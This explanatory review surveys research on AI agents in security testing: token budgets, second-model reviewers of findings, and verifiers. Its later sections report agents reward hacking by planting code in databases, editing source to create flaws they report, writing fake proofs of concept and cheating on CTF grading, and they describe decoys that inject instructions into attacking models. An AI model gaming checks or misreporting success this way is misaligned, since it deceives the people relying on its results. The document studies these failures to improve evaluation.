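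Newer models can use far larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 CTF challenges. Each model had five attempts per challenge and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When a model's record grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The threshold for "still improving" was low (one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens), but some of the late gains were substantial. In related tests, AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

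AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a likely reason for the steady rise. For each task, it compares the fewest tokens any model needed with the time a skilled person would take, and finds that the two grew roughly in proportion. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. Each increase in the budget therefore brings another group of longer tasks within reach. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

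The token budget also greatly affects estimates of model capability. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models this is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May. For models released in the past year, progress looks about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, measured at 2.5 million tokens, may understate how fast capabilities have grown.

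The effect of budgets beyond the largest tested is less clear. In May, AISI expected performance on its ranges to keep improving past 100 million tokens, particularly for recent models. But McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview, the newest of the five models they compared, levelled off on The Last Ones before that point, at a high average number of completed steps. Three of the other four were still improving.

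### What the extra spending buys

Kassianik and colleagues measured the effect of the dollar budget. They let models spend up to $2.10 on each Cybench attempt, and afterwards counted every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

| Model | Success with $0.80 | Success with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |

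GPT-5.5 gained least because it had already solved most challenges cheaply. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, made up for weaker individual steps by taking more of them. Most models solved few further challenges after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving some after 800. It cost less than half as much per solved challenge as Claude Opus 4.8.

Extra spending helped the same model much less in defensive work, where the researchers had agents investigate recorded attacks by searching a company's security logs. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. More money gives an agent in a CTF more chances to recover from a false start, but in these investigations it often paid for further searches after the agent had already missed the important evidence.

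Longer attempts eventually stop being worth the money on offensive tasks too. Irregular proposes measuring this by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

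### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with a fixed budget and a resettable target can use the whole budget on one long attempt or split it among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options, though not on security tasks. The closest match was TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. With a budget of ten million tokens, one long attempt solved 66% of the tasks on average, while 72% were solved by at least one of ten short attempts. Below about five million tokens, the single attempt did better because the short ones ended too early. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when it was split. If the same holds for hacking, restarts may matter less as models get better at recovering from their own mistakes.

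An agent can also try again within a single run. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers 175 runs in which the first proof of concept failed. In 55 of them, or 31%, the agent later produced one that worked, but attempts after the second rarely succeeded. In one run, the agent produced 243 candidates before time ran out, and none worked. In almost every run, the agent stated a theory of the flaw within its first few messages. The successful runs differed from the rest in how accurately the agent built the input its theory called for, and in whether it debugged that input after a failure or just generated another.

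Another option is to give the next attempt to a different model. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 repair tasks in at least one of four attempts. Muse Wonder solved 197 and Gemini 4 Argon 193, and the three models together solved 226. They had 12 attempts per task between them rather than four, so some of the increase would probably have come from repetition alone. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so a different model may solve a task that one model has repeatedly failed.

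## What changes when a second model reviews the findings?

A second model that reviews an agent's findings can remove false ones, but it may also remove true ones. Measuring this trade-off properly requires running the same agent with and without the reviewer, as Moutesidis (2026) did in two experiments in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*.

### The stage that Moutesidis removed

The agent plans and runs a test of a website, then writes up its findings. Each finding must cite captured evidence, such as a request and the server's reply. Fixed rules can then mark the finding false or lower its severity, but never raise it. Next, a second model compares the finding with its evidence and gives a verdict.

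The reviewing model judges whether a flaw is real, and ordinary code enforces its verdict. The code keeps rejected findings out of the report and lets the reviewer restore a lowered severity only if the reviewer quotes the supporting evidence word for word.

### Twenty runs with and without the review

In the first experiment, the agent attacked OWASP Juice Shop, an online shop built with deliberate flaws for security training. Moutesidis ran the agent ten times with the review stage and ten times without, in random order. The agent used Claude Sonnet 5 in every run, and each run began with a fresh copy of the shop and no memory of earlier runs. Moutesidis preregistered the study, fixing the design, measures and statistical tests in a dated document before the first run.

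| Median per run | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed before the report | 2 | 0 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Precision | 0.471 | 0.353 |
| Recall on a list of known flaws | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The review suppressed between one and ten findings per run. If the review had no effect, a precision gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments (p = 0.0087). The two groups still overlapped, since the worst run with the review had a precision of 0.294 and the best run without it had 0.476. Even with the review, more than half of the reported findings in a typical run were false.

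The difference in recall could easily be chance (p = 0.158). The reviewer may still lower recall, because ten runs per group may be too few to detect a modest loss. The list of known flaws was also short and incomplete. It had 20 entries, two of which described the same flaw. Without the duplicate, the medians are four of 19 with the review and three of 19 without. If the reviewer rejected a true finding that was not on the list, recall would not change.

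### The reviewer or the rules?

The first experiment switched off the reviewer and the code around it together, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. For the second, also preregistered, Moutesidis built four versions of the agent and ran each five times on Juice Shop and five times on VAmPI, for 40 runs in total. VAmPI is a practice target that serves other programs rather than people using browsers.

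| Version | Median precision on Juice Shop | Findings rejected by the reviewer | Findings rejected by the fixed rules | True findings kept (both targets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.400 | – | – | 96.2% |
| Fixed rules only | 0.312 | – | 0 | 100% |
| Reviewer only | 0.444 | 11 | – | 98.9% |
| Both | 0.500 | 18 | 0 | 93.8% |

The reviewer made 29 rejections, and the fixed rules made none. The version with neither the reviewer nor the rules still lost true findings because of a few simple text filters that ran in all four versions. Across the study, these filters wrongly flagged five true findings, and the reviewer restored three. Without a reviewer, the agent could not correct these mistakes.

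Moutesidis concludes that a developer who can add only one of the two components should choose the reviewer. The rules still limit exaggerated severity ratings and leave a record of each decision. The experiment showed no sign that the two components strengthen each other's effect on precision (p = 0.72), but five runs per version on each target may have been too few to detect one. The VAmPI results could not help settle this, because nearly every finding there was true in every version.

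The full version kept 76 of 81 true findings (93.8%). Moutesidis had required it to keep at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The result did not meet this standard because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. One of the lost findings was an account takeover. To protect login details, the agent's software had blacked out the part of the evidence that identified the user, and the reviewer rejected the finding because it could not quote the missing text.

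By another count, the loss of true findings looks larger. The full version suppressed 19 findings, 18 through the reviewer and one through the text filters, and five of the 19 were true. The published rates imply that the other 14 came from a pool of 62 false findings, so 48 false ones still reached the report. Across both targets, suppression raised the share of true findings from 57% (81 of 143) to 61% (76 of 124). That gain is much smaller than the gap between 0.312 and 0.500 on Juice Shop, even allowing for VAmPI, where there was little to remove. Differences in what the agent happened to propose in those runs probably explain part of the gap between versions.

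### Why the pilot's result collapsed

Moutesidis had first run a pilot with five versions of the agent and three runs of each. The pilot's write-up described the reviewer's benefit as "clean". Moutesidis then told a language model to look for flaws in the result, and most of it did not hold up under that criticism.

The first problem was the grading. A program sorted the findings by keywords in their titles, using rules Moutesidis had written after seeing those titles. It counted any finding that matched no keyword as false. In seven of the 15 runs, it marked as false a finding that the agent had recorded as real in its own severity log.

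The model that graded the findings had also made errors, because it received only a short summary of the evidence for each one and marked findings false when their proof was stored elsewhere. The full version of the agent came out worst of the five. When the grader received all the evidence, the same runs came out best.

The statistical evidence was also weak. Every run with the reviewer scored higher than every run without it, but chance alone would produce such a perfect separation in one comparison out of ten. This is because six scores can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those ways one group beats the other completely. The pilot's five versions allowed ten pairwise comparisons, and it found one perfect separation, the number that chance would produce on average. In another version, the agent's instructions described it as "a controlled arm" of an experiment.

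None of this required bad faith, because someone who builds, runs and grades an agent makes many small decisions after seeing the data and can easily stop looking for errors once the expected answer appears. Preregistration rules out many of those decisions, but it can't make the grader accurate, and the later experiments still relied on models for grading.

### How far to trust a model's grades

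The graders in both experiments were not told which version of the agent had produced a finding, but they belonged to the same model family as the agent, so they may accept the same weak evidence. Moutesidis set the findings aside for human graders, who had not yet judged them when the paper appeared. Precision and the count of lost true findings depend on the model graders' judgements, but the number of suppressed findings does not.

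Duarte and colleagues had a human check such grades when they tested ABSENTIA, their system for finding missing permission checks. In its full form, an agent must state the rule that a page should enforce and the request that would break it. This requirement cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77, while the number of known flaws detected rose from 18 to 19 out of 30. Precision, as graded by a model, also rose from 40.5% to 50.8%.

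A security expert then graded a sample of 73 findings without seeing the model's answers. In that sample, the model confirmed 50% of the findings from the full system and 43% of those from the simpler one, while the expert confirmed 42% and 43%. The expert and the model agreed on 85% of the individual findings, but only the model's grades showed an improvement. The sample is too small to show that precision stayed the same. However, no human has checked Moutesidis's gap of 12 percentage points, which is about as large as the gap in ABSENTIA's model grades.

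The other main limit is that both targets are practice applications, and a difference in precision could appear only on Juice Shop. The agent's instructions also included a sentence on whether the review stage was on, which could have changed what it proposed. Moutesidis saw no sign of this but could not rule it out.

### Measurements from other systems

The closest comparison on real software is in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026). They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a production program whose flaws were not public, and had each model re-check its own findings in a separate session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. A later review judged most of these true (680 true, 541 false and 11 uncertain), but many were duplicates of findings the model had kept. With the duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 true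 findings and lost 455. These totals include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and count a flaw again for each run that found it.

Most other measurements concern conventional scanners, which search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. *QASecClaw* (2026) combines the scanner Semgrep with a model specialised in code, so that Semgrep flags code broadly and the model only has to judge what was flagged.

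In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested several models and scaffolds as filters for scanner alerts. On a benchmark of small Java programs, 98.3% of the safe cases had been flagged by at least one of four scanners. The best filter, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent scaffold, reduced that to 6.3%. The researchers also measured how many of the benchmark's real flaws this filter dismissed, and tested it on 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, using flaws fixed after the model's training data ended.

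In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-based methods on 433 alarms that staff at the Chinese technology company Tencent had already judged. Simply asking a model worked badly. Claude Opus 4 removed 26% of the false alarms, but also 17% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, also checks whether the program can ever reach the reported error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) goes further with EVIDENT, which pairs a model with a formal analyser that tries to rule out the reported error.

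| Study | What the filter reviewed | False findings removed | True findings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moutesidis, full version | An agent's findings | 14 of 62 (23%) | 5 of 81 (6%) |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Models' own findings | Share unknown | 455 of 4,434 (10%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java benchmark | Scanner alerts | 94% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ | Scanner alerts | 21 of 22 (95%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
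| Du and colleagues, LLM4PFA | Scanner alerts | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, with GPT-5.5 | Scanner alerts | 102 of 160 (64%) | 0 of 40 |

In all the studies, model reviewers removed false findings, and in nearly all of them they also removed some true ones. The number of false findings they caught varied widely. Scanner alerts are probably easier to filter than an agent's findings, since many false alerts come from crude pattern matching and a model can recognise them by reading the surrounding code. An agent's false findings have already been judged real by one model, and *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that a reviewer with similar training may share the blind spots that produced them.

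Access to the code also matters. In Xiong and Zhang's C and C++ test, a model that had to answer in one step caught only eight of the 22 false alarms, and giving it the same files that the successful agent had opened did not help. The agent did better because it could decide what to read next. Moutesidis's reviewer worked from the evidence attached to each finding, so it may have had less information.

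The loss also varied widely by type of flaw. On the Java benchmark, the filter dismissed 1.1% of the real SQL injection flaws, where an attacker's input changes a database query, but 84.5% of the weak hashing flaws. It could follow input through a program, but often treated weak cryptography as poor practice rather than a vulnerability.

Some reviewing models reject more findings than others, real flaws as well as false alarms. On 50 alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold dismissed 93.3% of the false alarms but also two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same scaffold dismissed 38.7% of the false alarms and none of the real flaws.

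### Rules, refuters and people

Moutesidis's fixed rules rejected nothing, but stricter rules can remove many findings without a second reviewer. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which looks for flaws in the tools that programs offer to AI agents. It requires the model to cite code for each step of a suspected attack, then screens the results with pattern-matching rules. On 100 servers, these checks cut the number of reports from 519 to 150 and raised precision from 32% to 83%. People confirmed the findings by running the attacks, so these figures don't depend on a model's grades. The checks also lost 44 of the 168 confirmed flaws, or 26%, a greater loss than Moutesidis measured.

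Agarwal instead told reviewers to refute each candidate flaw. They rejected about 135 of 171. Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected flaws were real, but at least one was. The reviewers unanimously rejected a flaw in the image-colour library lcms2 because they thought an attack would need a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for a way to make the attack practical, reduced the file to 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw received a CVE number. In an earlier campaign, ten reviewers unanimously endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist, and a single test on the running software disproved it. Agreement between similar models is weak evidence, because they can make the same mistake.

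Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much work a false alarm creates and what happens to rejected findings. At Tencent, people spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would have removed about 308 of the 328 false alarms, saving roughly 50 to 100 hours of work for about $50 in model fees, but it would also have lost about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting a model discard alerts automatically. A team can instead use the model's verdicts to decide which findings people read first, and keep the rejected ones available for review.

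## Why do checks accept attacks that did not work?

Running an attack and looking for its effect gives better evidence than a model's opinion, but such checks also pass attacks that did not work. This can happen when the agent produces the expected effect without exploiting any flaw, the check looks for the wrong effect, or the target returns false information.

These failures bear on security researchers' frequent claim that their field is unusually easy to check. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, listed "Perfect Verification" among their principles for building agents and wrote that software can verify solutions "with absolute certainty" if researchers set up the tasks properly. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that tools such as AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Both teams worked mainly on memory errors.

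### An agent that made its own evidence

A cross-site scripting flaw lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser, so the obvious check is to open the page in a real browser and see whether the code runs. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) gave this check to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could read each application's source code, run commands on its server and log in to any of the test accounts. It claimed 111 flaws across 27 web applications, of which 10 were real.

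The browser had run the code each time, but in most cases no outside attacker could have put it there. In those cases the agent was reward hacking, meaning that it satisfied the verifier without doing the task. Often it wrote the code straight into the application's database. It could also edit the application's source to add the flaw that it then reported. Or it could bypass the application and place the code directly in the page, because it controlled the browser that the verifier was watching.

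Other false successes did go through the application, but they relied on an administrator's access or affected only the attacker. Some applications deliberately let administrators add their own code to pages, and an agent with an administrator's password can use that feature and report it as a flaw. Code that runs only in the attacker's own browser doesn't count as a successful attack either, since it harms nobody else.

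### How RECEIPT closes the shortcuts

Lyu and colleagues responded by building RECEIPT, a verifier that lets the agent explore freely in one copy of the application but tests its claims in another. The agent can submit only a script that plays the attacker and a list of actions for the victim. The verifier starts a fresh copy for each submission, so anything the agent changed in the database or source code while exploring does not affect the test.

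The format of the proof limits what each side can do. The attacker's script can send web requests, as a stranger on the internet could, but it can't run commands on the server or open its files. The victim's part consists of a page address and ordinary actions, such as clicking, filling in a form and scrolling, which the verifier performs in its own browser. This part can't contain code.

Before each run, the researchers also decide who is the attacker and who is the victim, using the application's security documentation if it has any. The verifier gives the script only the attacker's login and changes the passwords of all more powerful accounts, so an administrator's password from the exploration stage no longer works. The script may still use administrator powers that it gains through a genuine flaw during the test. The verifier accepts the attack only if code in the victim's page calls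 a particular function with a random token created for that test.

Lyu and colleagues added these defences one at a time on the 27 applications:

| Check | Flaws reported | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own attacks | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Code must run in a browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The same, in a fresh copy | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The same, with the restricted proof format | 32 | 14 | 44% |
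| The same, with separate attacker and victim roles | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The plain browser check had much lower precision than the agent's own judgment. When the agent judged itself, it often saw its code in the text of a page, assumed that the code had run, and stopped. The browser check ruled out that mistake but relied on a signal that the agent could trigger in other ways. Conventional scanners use similar browser checks without this problem, because they test an application from outside and can't edit it.

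The number of real flaws found also rose, from five to 14. In most of the experiments with reviewing models, stricter filtering lost some true findings. But RECEIPT tells the agent why it rejected a claim, and the agent keeps searching, so blocking a false success can lead to a real one. The step from 13 to 14 means little with only 27 applications, but the overall rise is large.

The full evaluation covered 95 targets with a budget of $20 each. Fifty were the latest releases of popular applications, in which RECEIPT confirmed 30 flaws. Twenty-four of these were previously unknown, and maintainers had acknowledged 12 when the paper appeared. When the same agent judged its own work on these applications, it reported 27 flaws, of which 10 were real. Only four of those came with a proof that worked as submitted. Three conventional scanners found none.

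One of the new flaws was in Docmost, a program for shared documents. An attacker could upload an image file containing code, then use a weakness in how the program serves profile pictures to make the code run for anyone who opened a link. Finding this required the agent to read the source code and see how two separate features fitted together. This access made the agent useful but also made reward hacking possible, so RECEIPT restricts how the agent proves an attack while leaving it free to explore.

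The other 45 targets had known flaws, published after the model's training data ended. RECEIPT recovered the known flaw in 16 of them (36%) and found a different real flaw in another six. It accepted no false findings across the 95 targets. The researchers checked the findings by hand, but they used the same definitions of attacker and victim as the verifier. If they had wrongly treated a trusted author as an attacker, neither check would have caught the mistake.

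### Proofs that only look like proofs

Agents can also fake a result without tampering with the verifier, by writing a proof of concept that never exercises the flaw. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, gave coding agents 192 bug reports about large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, half of which were false. For each report, the agent had to produce a working proof or say that it could not. Claude Code produced a supposed proof for 96% of the false reports, and OpenAI's Codex for 85%. Proofs that the researchers rejected included programs that imitated the software under test.

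AnyPoC divides this work among several agents. An analyser compares the report with the source code, and a generator then builds and runs a proof. A checker reruns the proof in a fresh workspace. It can't see the generator's reasoning and is instructed to trust its own results over any evidence it receives. AnyPoC used the same underlying models as the plain agents, and rejected 85% of the false reports with Claude and 96% with GPT.

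The comparison is partly biased towards AnyPoC, because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected in an earlier run. It did about as well on the other half, which came from public bug trackers. However, the analyser made 72% of the correct rejections on average by reading code, before any proof existed, and the final checker made less than 8%.

AnyPoC also rejected 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude and 33 with GPT. It still produced more valid proofs than the plain agents (62 against 43 with Claude, and 61 against 47 with GPT), because so many of the plain agents' submissions were broken. Zhao and colleagues also ran plain Claude Code twice on every report, which brought its cost close to AnyPoC's. The two runs together gave valid proofs for 56 bugs, but someone would have had to find these among 366 submissions, compared with 82 submissions for AnyPoC's 62 valid proofs.

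In a larger search, AnyPoC helped three researchers reduce about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs in 12 programs. Developers confirmed 108, although many of the bugs did not affect security.

*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined how such fakes work by having agents write proofs for 20 known flaws in Java programs. To pass the automatic check, a proof had to finish without an error and print a success message. In some runs, it also had to reach a line of code that an analysis tool had marked as a likely location of the flaw. Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but when the researchers compared the code those proofs had executed with the known location of the flaw, only 65 had reached it.

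The researchers inspected the failures by hand. Some proofs contained the expected result in their own code. Others included their own copy of the vulnerable function and attacked that, or printed a success message even after the attack had failed. Others used the program legitimately, for example by asking it to create a file when they were supposed to trick it into creating one. Some errors began earlier, when a model described the flaw too vaguely or picked the wrong part of the program to attack.

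Requiring the proof to reach a marked line helped. Of the proofs that passed without this requirement, 58% missed the real flaw, compared with 33% of those that passed with it. The agents also received more guidance in the second case, which may explain part of the improvement. Even comparing a proof with the flaw's known location isn't conclusive, because a harmless request can run through vulnerable code without exploiting it.

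### Shortcuts to the flag

CTF challenges are vulnerable as well. NIST's CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, describes two ways models cheat in evaluations. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring. For instance, some models crashed a server by overloading it instead of exploiting a particular flaw, as the task required.

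NIST's CAISI found three cases on Cybench in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 did. The flag matched the key each time, so the checking program made no error, but the match did not show that the model could carry out the attack. Blocking internet access prevents this shortcut.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own flag-based tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. The cheating included actions the instructions explicitly prohibited, so a written rule is not enough to prevent it.

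### When the check is weak

An agent can falsely pass a check without exploiting it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from cases in which the agent makes an ordinary attempt, fails, and passes because the check is too weak to detect the failure. The score is the same either way, so a reviewer has to read the trajectory to tell which happened. The remedies also differ, because isolating the agent from the verifier prevents tampering but doesn't fix a check that tests for the wrong thing.

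Chen's audit shows how weak such checks can be. Of 30 apparent successes, 20 also appeared on repaired software. Each of the 102 attempts in the benchmark came with a script that contained both the attack and its own test of success. When Chen replaced the attack with harmless input in 19 cases, seven scripts still signalled success, nine did not, and three gave no usable answer.

To measure the scripts' own success messages, Chen counted a case as genuine if it passed the patched-version test.

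| | Genuine (10) | Not genuine (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Script reports success | 6 | 11 |
| Script does not report success | 4 | 9 |

The scripts recognised 60% of the genuine cases (their sensitivity) and correctly reported no success in 45% of the others (their specificity). The message therefore appeared in 60% of the genuine cases and 55% of the others, so it barely helped to tell them apart.

These figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 31–83% for sensitivity and 26–66% for specificity. All 30 cases had produced some sign of success, such as a crash or a message. The calculation omits attempts that produced nothing, and including them would probably raise the specificity. Chen fixed the protocol in advance but calls the results exploratory, because the planned statistical analysis needs more than one benchmark.

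One script printed its success message without checking whether the attack had worked. Others treated an error that the software raises by design as a sign of success. A script for Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, reported a failure even though the attack had run code on the target, because the script was waiting for a file that nothing created.

In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different CVE from the one its folder named, and some of these scripts tested the wrong flaw. No check on the attack's effect would catch that. Only two cases passed all of Chen's tests, which required the effect to match the published description, disappear on the repaired version, and not occur with harmless input. Chen could not run every test on every case, so a few more may be genuine.

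Weak checks are common outside security too. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. Leading models could pass the checks on 323 of them (16%) without solving the task, even though they couldn't see the checks' source code. The paper proposes having one agent attack the check and another repair it, while a solver confirms that the repaired check still accepts a legitimate solution. Without the solver, the repairs could make the check reject correct work.

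### Targets that return false evidence

Even an honest agent with a sensible check can reach the wrong conclusion if the target's replies are false. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ATOBench* on the practice shop OWASP Juice Shop. They placed a program between the agent and the shop that passed on the agent's requests unchanged but altered some of the replies. The attacks still worked on the server, but the agent saw evidence that they had failed.

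The experiment had 450 runs in 225 pairs. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task once with genuine replies and once with altered ones. There were five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and three kinds of alteration:

- When an agent used a database injection successfully, the altered reply showed a failed login or an empty search result. This happened every time the agent sent a recognisable attack.
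- When an agent opened another customer's shopping basket, the reply made it look like the agent's own, empty basket. This happened twice, and the third request received a genuine reply.
- The shop's login tokens contained a hash of the user's password, which they should not. The altered reply removed the hash from the first token, but later logins returned it.

A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained evidence of the flaw, reported it, and supported the report with that evidence. Models graded the reports, and a human expert reviewed all 450.

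| Flaw | Success with genuine replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Database injection | 33 of 75 (44%) | 0 of 75 |
| Another customer's basket | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| Password hash in the login token | 63 of 75 (84%) | 44 of 75 (59%) |

Agents often recovered from the alteration with the basket and the token, but never with the database injection. We counted pairs of runs in which the agent found the flaw with genuine replies, met the alteration in the other run, and left a usable record. The agent still succeeded in the altered run in 38 of 48 pairs for the token, 13 of 21 for the basket, and 0 of 22 for the database injection.

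With altered database replies, the agent in the median pair took 14 more actions than it did with genuine replies, and repeated itself nine more times. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a substantially different approach, but none of these attempts produced proof. Doubling the time limit in a further 18 pairs did not help. Agents reported a database injection in 16 of those runs with genuine replies and in none with altered ones.

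This doesn't show that database injection is the easiest flaw to hide. Its alteration continued for as long as the agent sent recognisable attacks, while the other two stopped after one or two replies, so an agent could recover from those by asking again. The researchers had confirmed that the program would not recognise one differently written request that revealed the flaw, but no agent found that request within the limit of 40 tool calls. A larger limit might have changed the result.

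Most of the errors here are missed flaws, the reverse of what happened with RECEIPT's browser check. A company whose penetration tester relies on such an agent could receive a clean report on a vulnerable application. A verifier with direct access to the server would avoid this, because it could check the database for the attack's effect. A company testing its own software can arrange that access, but an outside attacker usually sees only the target's responses.

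### Deception as a defence

Defenders can exploit this dependence on the target's replies. They have long used honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract intruders for study. An attacker that breaks into a honeypot makes a false accept because it mistakes a worthless break-in for a success. Altered replies like those in ATOBench instead lead the attacker to abandon an attack that worked.

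Several teams have adapted decoys for use against language models. Some earlier designs, such as Mantis, hide instructions in a decoy's replies to derail the attacking model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. *AgentTrap* (2026) instead describes a honeypot that adjusts its false replies to what the agent has already done, so the deception stays consistent over many steps. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake files and a canary credential, a false login that alerts the defender when someone tries it. These decoys work whether or not the model obeys hidden instructions.

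Decoys can cost an attacker money as well as reveal the attack. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent has a limited budget and may spend much of it on machines that don't matter. But unlike a fixed attack script, an agent can notice signs of deception and move on. In *Rouxii* (2026), researchers gave an attacking agent a guide to such signs. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the agent then correctly identified publicly available honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without the guide. Defenders who build their own decoys may do better, since nobody has published a guide to them.

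It is hard to say how much protection deception adds. *Optional Traps* notes that few studies compare it with an equally secure system that has no decoys. ATOBench includes matched runs without deception, but it measures whether agents prove and report a flaw, not whether they do damage. The injected commands still ran on the server, so an attack meant to delete data would have deleted it despite the false reply. A defender who can recognise an attack well enough to falsify the reply could often block the request too. A false reply has the advantage of not revealing that anyone noticed the attack, but the company has to turn it off for its own testers.

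### How far verification can be perfect

The claim of perfect verification holds best for the narrow question of whether an input made a program access memory that it should not. AddressSanitizer answers this reliably if the verifier, not the agent, builds and runs the program. In addition to the 112 confirmed Firefox bugs, Carlini and colleagues report that they had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg.

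Success is harder to confirm when the agent has to find a particular flaw. In Glazunov and Brand's benchmark, some test programs contained a safety check that stopped the program whenever it read an unexpected character. Models could easily trigger this crash, which counted as success even though the task was to find a memory error. After the researchers removed the safety check and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Although the original crashes were real, many did not show the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

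Capturing a secret flag doesn't prove that an agent exploited the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 repaired flaws in which the agent has to gain control of a program and retrieve a newly generated flag. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The benchmark therefore also uses a model to judge whether the agent exploited the flaw it was given, and that model can make mistakes.

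ExploitBench, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, uses a combination of mechanical checks instead of a model judge. It runs simpler exploits on both the flawed and the repaired software, and repeats advanced ones with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so that an agent can't pass by copying an address it saw earlier. A separate scan of the trajectories looks for other forms of cheating. This works because the benchmark covers 41 known flaws in one program, V8, which runs the code of web pages in Chrome, and the repaired versions already exist.

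When a flaw depends on who is allowed to do what, people still have to state the rule, as they did when they specified RECEIPT's attacker and victim. Lyu and colleagues expect similar methods to work for other flaws with a visible effect on the server, but each would need its own definition of success. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so their results don't show how well they would do on flaws that lack such a test.

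## How do a verifier's errors add up?

Even if a verifier is nearly always right, a large share of the results it accepts can be false, because an agent that keeps trying gives it many wrong results to judge. That share depends on how often the agent succeeds and how often the verifier errs.

### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct result after up to N attempts at one task. It uses three quantities:

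- p, the chance that a single attempt is right
- t, the chance that the verifier accepts a right result
- f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result

The probability that an attempt produces a right result and the verifier accepts it is a = tp, and the probability that it produces a wrong result and the verifier accepts it is f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts an attempt's result with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

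Suppose the agent stops at the first accepted result. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability a. To succeed on the second, the verifier must first reject one attempt, so the probability is (1 − s)a. For the third it is (1 − s)²a, and so on. Adding up N of these terms gives

success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

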